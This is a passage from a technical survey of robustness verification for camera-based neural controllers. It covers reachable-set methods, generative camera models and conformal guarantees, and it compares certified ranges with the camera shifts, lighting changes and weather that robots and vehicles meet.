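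### A tilted mount and a flickering lamp

It also matters whether a transformation parameter stays the same throughout a run. A misaligned camera mount keeps the same tilt, whereas a flickering lamp changes the brightness from frame to frame.

Suppose the controller in the example overcorrects, with u = −2x, so that the deviation d follows d′ = −0.9d + error. A constant error of 0.02 never pushes the deviation above 0.02, because each step reverses the sign of the old deviation and the new error largely cancels it. If the error changes sign at every frame, it always increases the size of the deviation, which reaches 0.18 after 20 steps. A proof that covers only the constant error from a tilted mount would therefore be of little use for bounding the deviation under flicker, where the error changes between frames.

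A proof that lets the parameter take any value in its range at every step covers both changing and constant parameters. But it may fail unnecessarily if the parameter can't change during the run. To exploit a constant parameter, a method can add it to the state as a number that never changes. This only helps if the method tracks which states go with which parameter values. A method that encloses the states in a box after each step loses this information, so it has to split the parameter's range at the start and follow each piece separately. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the strength of a simulated car's brakes this way in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*.

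### From image bounds to a reachable set

The reachable set after a given number of steps contains every state the system can be in at that point. It can rarely be computed exactly, so methods compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If this larger set contains no unsafe states at any step, the system is safe for that many steps.

Alexander Estornell, Leonard Jung and Michael Everett compute such sets in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (July 2025). They get their pixel bounds from DeepG, which transforms a whole picture at once, but the objects in a scene often move in different ways. One of their test systems is Acrobot, a standard simulated control task with two linked arms. When the upper arm swings, it carries the lower arm with it, and the lower arm can also turn about the joint between them.

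The method starts from a range of possible states and computes the next range as follows:

1. It cuts the scene into parts. Each part has a picture and a mask, which marks the pixels that the part covers.
2. It ties the movement of each part to the state. In Acrobot, the upper arm turns by its joint angle θ₁. The lower arm turns by θ₂ and also shifts by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the length of the upper arm in pixels.
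3. DeepG computes linear bounds for every pixel of each part and each mask over the current range of angles.
4. The method blends the parts into one picture. A part with colour Y and mask α turns a background pixel B into αY + (1 − α)B, and later parts cover earlier ones in the same way. CROWN bounds the products.
5. CROWN carries the pixel bounds through the controller to get a range of actions, and the equations of motion then give a range of next states.

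Repeating these steps from each new range gives reachable sets further into the future. Here, the transformation parameters are functions of the state, so the proof covers uncertainty about where the arms are. The framework can also handle brightness and contrast changes, but the experiments don't include them.

Estornell and colleagues tested the method on Acrobot, Pendulum (a single swinging arm) and CartPole (a moving cart that balances a pole). For each system and picture size, they trained a six-layer, fully connected controller with reinforcement learning. The times in the table cover only bounding the picture and exclude the controller and the motion.

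| System | 10 × 10 pixels | 25 × 25 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 s | 0.36 s | 1.13 s | 4.32 s |
| CartPole | 2.48 s | 4.83 s | 5.96 s | 17.28 s |
| Acrobot | 2.34 s | 4.92 s | 6.03 s | 26.20 s |

With 100 times as many pixels, the computation takes 7 to 36 times as long. If these times are for one step, computing the picture bounds alone for 20 steps of Acrobot at the largest size would take about nine minutes. It would probably take longer, because DeepG is slower on wider ranges and the ranges widen over time.

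To measure how loose the sets are, the team simulated many runs and compared the most extreme states with the computed limits. The gap grew with the number of steps in all three systems. It grew fastest for the Acrobot controller with 100 by 100 pixel images, and the limits on the lower arm's angle were much wider than those on the upper arm's. Larger images generally gave looser sets, possibly because they are harder to bound or because the controllers trained on them behave more erratically. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because each image size has its own controller. They also don't check whether the sets avoid an unsafe region, so they demonstrate the method but don't show that any controller is safe.

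### How a reachable set grows too large

Part of the slack can come from bounding the action separately from the state that caused it. Suppose the lane-keeping controller reads its position from a pixel p, which differs from x by at most 0.01, and steers with u = −0.6p. Then x′ lies within 0.006 of 0.5x. If x starts between 0 and 0.1, the next state is between −0.006 and 0.056, a narrower range.

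A method that first computes a range of actions gets −0.066 to 0.006. Adding this to the range of 1.1x, which is 0 to 0.11, gives −0.066 to 0.116. The range has widened because it includes cases where the vehicle is at one end of its range and takes the action meant for the other end. The width then grows by more than 70% per step and exceeds 4,700 after 20 steps, while the true width settles near 0.024. Estornell and colleagues also combine a range of states with a range of actions in their formula for the next reachable set. They expect tighter results from bounding several steps together.

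Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this loss one-step error and distinguish it from multi-step error, which arises when a method rounds its set to a coarser shape after every step. They illustrate multi-step error with a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. A grid of 100 by 100 cells covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, so each cell is 0.6 metres long. In a step of 0.05 seconds, a car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres, but if it crosses a cell boundary, the method counts the whole next cell as reachable. In the method's analysis, the car can therefore advance one cell per step, or 12 metres per second, and hit an obstacle 60 metres away within five seconds.

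The method proved none of the 10,000 cells safe when it analyzed one step at a time. Cai and colleagues then joined three steps into one large network and rounded only at the end, which proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations from another 3,463 cells ended in a collision, so 3,868 remained undecided. Joining more steps would have helped, but the combined network became too slow to verify.

### A landing camera built from ReLUs

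An earlier method, *NNLander-VeriF*, avoids image bounds by writing the camera as a network. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) consider an aircraft approaching a runway made up of two straight lines. The camera produces a 16 by 16 pixel image, in which a pixel is on if a runway line crosses it and off otherwise.

Perspective requires dividing by depth, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore move the division out of the camera model by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image, instead of by its height and distance. Whether the line crosses the edge of a pixel then depends on the signs of four expressions that are linear in the new state variables, one of which is a difference of products of the end coordinates. The signs can be compared using absolute values, because |a + b| = |a| + |b| only if a and b don't have opposite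 signs, and two ReLUs compute an absolute value. The camera model needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line and goes in front of the controller.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that this network produces the same images as the camera. This can't be strictly true, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously, while a pixel in their camera model switches abruptly from off to on. The sign test gives zero on one side of the switch and a gradually increasing number on the other, so an exact match would require a final threshold.

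To prove safety over time, the method works backward from the safety requirement to the accuracy the actions need. In the opening example, keeping the deviation below 0.5 for 20 steps requires action errors below 0.0087. For the aircraft, the method divides the state space into 4,096 cubes and uses the equations of motion to bound how far two runs from the same cube can separate. It then looks for the largest difference in action within a cube for which every path over 20 steps avoids the unsafe region. Finally, a network verifier checks that the controller stays within this limit in each cube. Certificates for single images can contribute to a safety proof as long as they cover whole regions of states.

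The limit they found was 1.1 radians per second in pitch rate, or about 63 degrees per second, so the requirement was not strict. Checking a cube took 76 seconds on average, so checking all of them would take about 3.6 days. The proof does not establish that the aircraft lands, because the 20 steps cover only two seconds of flight and the unsafe region is a single combination of height, distance and pitch. Santa Cruz and Shoukry also note that their camera model leaves out noise and may not suit realistic scenes.

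### Generated pictures in place of the camera

Most scenes are too complicated for a hand-built camera model. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) instead train a network to generate the images in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Their example is an aircraft with a camera on its wing, taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. The controller estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ from an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image, then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

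They trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. It consists of a generator, which produces pictures, and a second network, which is trained to distinguish them from the training pictures. The generator takes p, θ and two free numbers that represent any other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that has 4 inputs instead of 128 and outputs the steering action.

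The team divided the states into a 128 by 128 grid. For each cell, a verifier found the range of steering angles over all values of the free numbers, and the equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. For starting positions up to 10 metres from the centreline and headings up to 10 degrees off, the reachable set shrank towards the centre of the runway and stopped changing after 16 seconds. From then on, the aircraft stays in that set as long as its camera sees only pictures the generator can produce.

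To check this condition, Katz and colleagues searched for the generated picture closest to each training picture. The matches were close but not exact, and new pictures could be further from any generated one. The training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the free numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced artefacts near the ends of the range. The narrower range was easier to verify and still covered the training pictures almost as well.

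Later work has mostly made these proofs tighter. On the taxiing problem, Cai and colleagues reduced the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240 by keeping the link between state and action and by joining two steps. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled all 10,000 cells of Cai and colleagues' braking problem, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in the other 3,464. More than half of the proofs also worked backwards from the collision to the states that could lead to it. The computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it for the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided.

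For colour pictures, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the free numbers with physical quantities that describe the lighting and weather, so each pass of the verifier covers a stated range of conditions. In 550 hours, the verifier proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, and nearly all the rest had yet to be analysed. The proof allows for conditions that change at every step, although they were fixed in the training runs. It therefore covers flickering light as well as steady light, though braking lasts only a few seconds and a proof would not normally need to cover flicker in that time.

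Geng and colleagues instead remove the free numbers, so each state has exactly one picture. On four simulated control tasks, this narrowed the range of computed safety margins by a factor of 1.9 to 69 compared with an adversarial generator. Some of that gain comes from certifying less, because a generator with one picture per state cannot represent a change in the weather.

### Which sets are sound for the real system

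None of these methods gives a reachable set that is sound for a physical robot or vehicle. Estornell and colleagues compute sets that are sound for a simulation with known equations of motion and images made of the stated parts. They list the method's dependence on the state, the dynamics and a scene that separates into parts as limitations, and say that real use would need further guarantees. They also warn that worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic to be useful. Abstract rendering could bound scenes that don't separate into flat parts, but its images also come from a model. The landing proof applies to an ideal camera and a runway with nothing around it.

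When a method uses a generator, its guarantee doesn't extend even to the simulator that supplied the training images. Cai and colleagues say that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces.

A limit that held at every state on the difference between the controller's actions on real and generated pictures would close this gap. The proof could then allow for an error up to that limit in the action at each step. Even a small limit can have a large effect. In the braking results of Geng and colleagues, the brake command differed by 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, on held-out pictures from the simulator. With the strongest brakes in their range, an error of this size in the same direction for all 20 steps changes the distance to the obstacle by about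 half a metre if the controller doesn't correct for it. That would use up a substantial part of the margin, since the cars start 6 to 8 metres away and have to stop within 3.5 metres of the obstacle without touching it.

### Camera offsets and robot arms

Robot arms increasingly use visuomotor policies, networks that turn camera images directly into movements. The image encoders in these policies are usually too large for useful bounds. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) therefore uses bounds only in training and obtains the final guarantee from random samples.

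The controller compresses the output of a frozen image encoder to 32 numbers, which a small network turns into actions. Shifting the camera slightly moved none of the 32 numbers by more than 0.240 for about 95% of held-out states. Set-based training takes a box of this size around the 32 numbers and computes a set that contains every action the small network can produce from it. The set is a zonotope, a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions with weights between −1 and 1, which preserves some of the links between the numbers. The training loss combines the usual term for imitating demonstrations with a penalty if the set is too wide.

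The main test is a simulated task from the LIBERO-10 benchmark, in which a robot puts a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and closes it. The robot has a fixed camera and one on its wrist. Huang and colleagues perturb only the fixed camera, changing its roll, pitch and yaw by up to 1 degree each and its position by up to 1 millimetre along each axis. They draw all six values independently and uniformly and keep them constant during each run, which models a misaligned camera rather than a shaking one.

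Calibrating the guarantee uses 200 starting situations, each with its own random camera offset and 16 stored states. At each state, the policy outputs a block of ten actions twice, once with the camera in its normal position and once with the offset. The score for a starting situation is the largest difference between the two blocks in any of the six movement coordinates, over all 16 states. For a 99% guarantee, conformal prediction takes the 199th smallest of the 200 scores as the radius q.

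The guarantee then applies to one new starting situation and one new camera offset, drawn in the same way as those used for calibration. With probability at least 99%, at all 16 states of that situation, every movement coordinate of all ten actions stays within q of its value for the normal camera position. The guarantee does not cover the opening and closing of the gripper.

The table compares set-based training with three alternatives. Each ran three times with different random seeds. Consistency training rewards similar actions for normal and shifted views, and adversarial training penalises the largest change that an attack finds inside the box. The last column gives the limits proved by bound propagation for the whole box. All figures are in the policy's action units.

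| Training | 99% radius in the three runs | Median | Proved limits for the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.231, 0.181, 0.191 | 0.191 | 321 to 691 |
| Consistency | 0.220, 0.201, 0.186 | 0.201 | 371 to 693 |
| Adversarial | 0.173, 0.138, 0.114 | 0.138 | 171 to 506 |
| Set-based | 0.111, 0.113, 0.077 | 0.111 | 1.7 to 3.3 |

Set-based training had the smallest radius in every run. In the first run, the adversarially trained policy also failed to reach the required 85% success rate. On 100 new starting situations, the radii held in 99% to 100% of cases.

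The proved limits are much tighter with set-based training but still 15 to 32 times as large as the sampled radius. They also cover only the box of 32 numbers, and the numbers for a shifted camera stayed inside it in 76% to 100% of the test situations, depending on the run. A deterministic guarantee would need a proof that the numbers stay inside the box for every permitted camera offset.

The 99% applies to starting situations and offsets together, not to each offset separately. Offsets in which all six values exceed 54% of their limits make up just under 1% of the draws, so the guarantee could hold even if the policy went beyond the radius for all of them. The 99% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With a calibration sample of 200 draws, the radius has about a 9% chance of covering fewer than 98% of new draws.

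The guarantee also doesn't cover a whole trajectory. The 16 states come from recorded runs with the camera in its normal position, and a shifted camera may lead the robot to other states. A constant offset can also push successive actions in the same direction, as in the opening example. The radius therefore doesn't limit where the arm ends up or rule out a collision.

A small radius also doesn't make a policy good, since a policy that ignores its camera would have a radius of zero. Across the benchmark's ten tasks, set-based training roughly halved the radius in the median case, compared with training on randomly shifted and rotated pictures. But it lowered the success rate with the normal camera position on six of the tasks. For placing soup and sauce in a basket, for example, the rate fell from 60% to 30%. Only three tasks reached 85% success with both the normal and the shifted camera,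 and on one of these, the bowl task, set-based training gave a slightly larger radius. The comparison used one run per task.

In new trials of the bowl task, the three policies from the main test succeeded in 86% to 88% of runs with the normal camera and 92% to 98% with the shifted one. Shifts of this size therefore did no measurable harm, so testing whether a smaller radius prevents failures would require larger shifts.

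## Certified ranges compared with the changes that robots and vehicles meet

How wide a certified range must be for a robot or vehicle depends on how far its camera shifts in use and how much the light and weather change. Several robotics studies from 2026 give these changes in physical units, and most also report how well current systems perform under them.

### Chosen ranges and measured conditions

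In all of these studies, the researchers chose the ranges themselves rather than taking them from records of how far cameras slip on working robots or how often thick fog settles on roads.

The smallest ranges concern how the camera is mounted. *CAP* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that walks over stairs and gaps using a depth camera, which records distances instead of colours. During training in simulation, the camera's position varies by up to 2 centimetres along each axis, its roll and yaw by up to 1 degree, and its pitch by up to 2 degrees. The designers chose these ranges to allow for an imprecise mount. No experiment isolates the effect of this variation or determines the offset at which the robot would fall.

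Tests with robot arms move the camera much further. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, rotated the cameras watching a real arm by 5, 10 and 15 degrees around the arm's base. They describe this range as typical of everyday disturbances such as sensor drift but give no measurements. A camera 1 metre from the base would move about 9 centimetres at 5 degrees and 26 centimetres at 15 degrees, and its direction of view would also change. In simulation, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *AnyCamVLA*, changed the camera's distance from the workspace by up to 15 centimetres and moved it around the workspace by up to 60 degrees. At a distance of 1 metre, a 60-degree orbit moves the camera by 1 metre.

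Even the mildest camera changes in a benchmark can be much larger than a camera mounting error. LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with altered conditions, has five levels of camera change. In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimated that the lowest level has a median rotation of 13.8 degrees and a median displacement of 28% of the distance to the scene.

*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) adds fog and rain to recorded driving sequences, with visibility from 200 down to 10 metres and rainfall from 3 to 200 millimetres per hour. It relates these values to standard meteorological categories, which makes the levels easy to interpret but doesn't show how often a vehicle meets them.

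### Robot policies with a moved camera

Most of the policies in the arm tests are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Lyu and colleagues ran several of them, without retraining, on the 1,599 camera changes in LIBERO-Plus. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed its task.

| Policy | Camera unmoved | Mildest level | Most severe level | All levels |
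|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8% | 93.5% | 22.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 97.5% | 55.6% | 76.5% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 90.5% | 48.3% | 68.0% |

At the mildest level, these three policies do about as well as they do when the camera hasn't moved. An older policy, OpenVLA, is much more fragile. Its success rate falls from 75.2% with the camera in place to 3.6% across all the changes.

Tolerance to camera changes was lower on the real arm than in simulation. With the cameras in their normal positions, π0 completed 63.3% of its tasks. This fell to 53.3% at 5 degrees, 39.3% at 10 degrees and 16.0% at 15 degrees. A second policy, GR00T N1.7, fell from 64.7% to 14.7% over the same range. Each figure comes from 300 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the decline. Both policies declined although they had trained on demonstrations from five camera positions. The simulated and real tests differ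 in tasks and training data, so they don't establish one tolerance for all robots.

Policies can be even more sensitive to the position of a camera on the robot's wrist. Heo and colleagues observed that moving this camera by 3 centimetres can halve the success rate. They suggest that policies depend on it for close-up information about contact with objects.

Lyu and colleagues also examined the first movement a policy plans after the camera has moved. Its direction was off by only 1 to 4 degrees, but its length was off by 17% to 28%. A certificate that bounds a policy's actions would have to rule out such errors.

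The timing of the change matters too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) compares changes made before a task with similar changes made during it. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the camera had moved beforehand and 60.8% when it moved partway through. Testing a policy with the camera moved before the task can therefore be a poor way to predict how it will perform if someone bumps the camera later.

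### Exposure and colour

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shifted the exposure of images by 0.45 to 0.65 EV in either direction. One EV is a doubling or halving of the light. Image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so if the shift acts on the light itself, it changes the stored pixel values by about 13% to 23%. The voting certificate for contrast changes of 40% covers this range, ignoring clipping. The deterministic certificate for contrast changes of 5% covers about 0.15 EV, a third of the smallest shift tested.

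These shifts are small to the eye but can change a large model's answers. On physics questions with images, the answer changed for 9.6% of questions with GPT-5.5 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, two leading models from earlier in 2026. It changed for 47.6% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% with Gemma-3-12B, two smaller open models. These rates probably count every question where at least one of several altered copies changed the answer. Jung and colleagues searched for such copies when building their benchmark, using three kinds of image change. They succeeded in 49% of the physics searches for Qwen3-VL-8B and 63% for Gemma-3-12B, close to the reported rates.

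For questions about robot scenes, the same kind of search varied exposure, lens smudging and motion blur. It found an altered image that changed the model's answer in 21% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B and 24% for Gemma-3-12B. These rates don't predict how often a robot's movements would fail, because answering questions differs from controlling a robot, but they show that a large model can be sensitive to changes for which smaller classifiers have certificates.

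The study also shifts the white balance by 1,000 to 3,000 kelvin. These shifts, like the light of a coloured lamp, cannot be converted into the hue angles of the colour certificates. Their effect also depends on the starting colour temperature, since a shift of 1,000 kelvin changes the colour of a warm lamp much more than that of daylight.

### Blur, fog and rain on the road

Hefny and colleagues define motion blur by the vehicle's speed and the exposure time, from 30 kilometres per hour and 33 milliseconds to 120 kilometres per hour and 100 milliseconds. During the exposure, the vehicle travels 0.275 metres at the lowest setting and 3.33 metres at the highest.

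The blur in pixels depends on these distances and on the scene's depth. Suppose a road sign is 10 metres ahead and appears 300 pixels from the point towards which the vehicle is driving. The blur streak is about 8.5 pixels long at the mildest setting and 150 pixels at the most severe. If the sign fills a crop 60 pixels wide and the software shrinks it to 32 pixels, the streaks become 4.5 and 80 pixels long. Only the mildest setting fits within the largest certified blur kernel, which is nine pixels long. The most severe setting is extreme, since a 100-millisecond exposure would keep the shutter open continuously at ten frames per second.

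Fog can be compared with a haze certificate only for an object at a known distance. Paterson and colleagues tested a classifier on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, and the predicted label changed at a haze strength of 0.0723. If the truck was 10 metres away, fog with a visibility of about 520 metres would produce the same haze. The lightest fog in the driving tests is more than twice as dense. This result comes from one photograph and a weak classifier, so it is little evidence of how networks in vehicles would behave.

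The systems in the driving tests perform SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which estimates a camera's path from its images while building a map. When night and fog were combined, ORB-SLAM3's average position error rose sharply, from 0.304 metres at a visibility of 24 metres to 28.255 metres at 21 metres. Hefny and colleagues found this threshold by repeatedly halving the interval between a success and a failure. As with the truck, such a search can miss a failure under milder conditions.

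### The ranges side by side

The table compares certified ranges with the ranges used in these tests. The hue range is an average per image, so it has no certified share.

| Change | Certified range | Share certified and network | Range in robot and vehicle tests | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Contrast ±40% with brightness ±0.4 | 61.4%, vote over ResNet-50 | 0.45 to 0.65 EV (Jung and colleagues) | Covered if the shift acts on the light |
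| Exposure | Contrast ±5% | 95.5%, seven-layer aircraft keypoint network | As above | About 0.15 EV |
| White balance | Hue shift of 58° on average | Six-layer CIFAR-10 network | 1,000 to 3,000 K (Jung and colleagues) | Not possible |
| Motion blur | Nine-pixel horizontal kernel | 38%, ResNet18 | 30 km/h with 33 ms to 120 km/h with 100 ms (Hefny and colleagues) | Requires depth and image size |
| Rotation in the image plane | ±10° | 65%, five-layer CIFAR-10 network | Roll of ±1° (*CAP*) | Same unit |
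| Rotation in the image plane | ±30° | 30.4%, vote over ResNet-50 | As above | Same unit |
| Camera pose | ±5 to ±10 cm or ±2.5° to ±7°, one movement at a time | 70.8% to 96.7%, vote over ResNet-50 | ±2 cm and ±1° to ±2° (*CAP*); 15 cm and 60° (Heo and colleagues) | Same units, but the tests combine movements |
| Camera pose | Yaw of up to 5° | 7%, small CIFAR-10 network | 5° to 15° around the arm's base (Li, Jiang and colleagues) | Same unit, different movement |
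| Fog | Blend of clear and foggy renderings, up to full strength | Two steering networks on one simulated highway route | Visibility of 200 to 10 m (Hefny and colleagues) | Not possible |
| Rain | None | None | 3 to 200 mm/h (Hefny and colleagues) | Not possible |

The widest ranges in the table come from voting. Apart from those for steering networks, the certificates cover only image classification or keypoints, so they do not apply to a robot's actions even where the units match.

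### Network size

ResNet18, the largest network in the blur tests, has 11.7 million parameters. OpenVLA has about 7 billion, roughly 600 times as many. *VLA-ZO* (Kim, Kim and Gong, 2026) reports that running π0.5 on 16 samples at once takes 12.74 GiB of memory. That figure does not include the bounds that a verifier would need to store for each layer.

Voting avoids those bounds but requires running the model many times. Heo and colleagues say that a vision-language-action model typically runs about ten times per second, so a vote over 1,000 images, processed one at a time, would take 100 seconds per decision. A vote over camera poses would also require software to generate the images. Heo and colleagues use a network that can generate two views in about 37 milliseconds, so 1,000 views would take about 18 seconds, and the certificate would cover only the generated images. Majority voting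 would also need a different rule for a policy, because a policy outputs a list of continuous movements.

Another option is to certify only the last part of the policy, as Huang and colleagues tried to do. Kim and colleagues divide these models into a vision-language part, which has most of the parameters, and a smaller part that produces the actions. Adapting only the action part of π0.5 raised its success rate under camera shifts from 48.3% to 58.2%, slightly more than adapting the vision part did. The action part can therefore compensate for some of the shift, but a deterministic certificate would still need bounds on the vision part's output.

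Some robots use smaller models. The part of *CAP* that sends commands to the legs has about 1,900 hidden neurons, fewer than the steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified. The depth image has 64 by 48 pixels, or 3,072 values, as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph. However, this image first passes through a larger recurrent network whose output also depends on earlier images, so a proof would have to cover that network over time.

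### The case for small ranges

Certified ranges are already as large as some of the changes that robots and vehicles meet. Each of the six mounting offsets in *CAP* is smaller than the range that Hu and colleagues certified for the same movement in their simulated room. A mounting offset also stays constant during a run. Where only one or two parameters vary, input splitting can widen the certified range.

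The room certificates cover one movement at a time, with a separately trained network for each, but a loose mount can change all six values together. Splitting six ranges quickly produces too many boxes to check. The deterministic certificates for the same room are also far narrower, typically covering a hundredth of a millimetre, or 1/2,000 of the 2-centimetre allowance.

Evidence from robot policies suggests that camera errors of about a degree do little harm. Lyu and colleagues' HOMEWARD system redraws the robot arm as the original camera would have seen it. When they misplaced that camera by 10 millimetres and 1 degree in the calculation, the success rate fell by at most 3.2 points. At 20 millimetres and 2 degrees, the largest loss was about 12 points. Only the drawn arm shifted in this test, so a real camera error could have a larger effect. For such small offsets, a certificate would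 mainly be useful for ruling out rare failures that tests miss.

HOMEWARD suggests a way to reduce large camera changes to nearly the certified scale. It estimates where the camera has moved, converts each image back to the original view and passes it to the unchanged policy. Across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, this raised π0.5's success rate from 76.5% to 95.1% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 62.5% to 77.6%. The median error in the estimated camera pose was 1.0 degree and 5.4 centimetres, which is close to the ranges certified in the simulated room. If a certificate could cover the remaining error, the policy would not need to be robust to the full camera change. But the restored images contain torn surfaces and filled-in areas, which no camera movement produces. The position error also exceeded 20 centimetres in 53 of the 1,599 cases.

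A flat-scene model would not be enough for this correction. When Lyu and colleagues used such a model, a homography computed from the true camera poses, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one set of tasks fell to 70.8%, from 79.7% with no correction.

### Combined changes and changes outside the set

Real changes usually occur together. On 2,400 LIBERO-Plus variants with altered lighting, noise, object layout or other conditions, π0.5 succeeded in 90.7% of runs with the camera in its original position and 78.2% when a large random camera movement was added. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 74.5% to 52.3%. The camera-only results pool movements of three sizes, so they do not show whether the changes make each other worse or their effects add up.

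The driving tests suggest that changes can make each other worse. For S3PO-GS, a SLAM system that models the scene with Gaussians, the heaviest rain raised the position error by 23%, the dirtiest lens raised it by 33%, and the two together raised it by 243%. For ORB-SLAM3, the increases were 31% for rain, 1% for the dirty lens and 45% for both. But the error of another system, DROID-SLAM, fell by 15% when its lens was both dirty and cracked. Hefny and colleagues also report very large errors for night with fog, but their trajectory results do not include either condition alone, so it is unknown how much combining them added to the error.

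A certificate could in principle cover a stated combination of changes, as the voting certificate does for blur, translation, contrast and brightness, but it does not apply to changes outside that combination. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies under 42 kinds of change, including moved objects, blocked paths, dropped frames and delayed actions. Changes made during a task lowered success rates by an average of 26.5 points. One execution-related change, set before the task began, reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to zero. Many of these changes alter what the robot has to do or how its commands take effect, so guaranteeing that its actions stay the same would sometimes guarantee the wrong response.

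Complete loss of the image also falls outside any useful transformation set. The humanoid in *CAP* completed 39 of 40 trials with its camera clear or partly blocked. With the camera fully covered, it relied on the sensors in its body and climbed stairs in all five trials, but it failed all 15 trials on platforms, gaps and mixed terrain.
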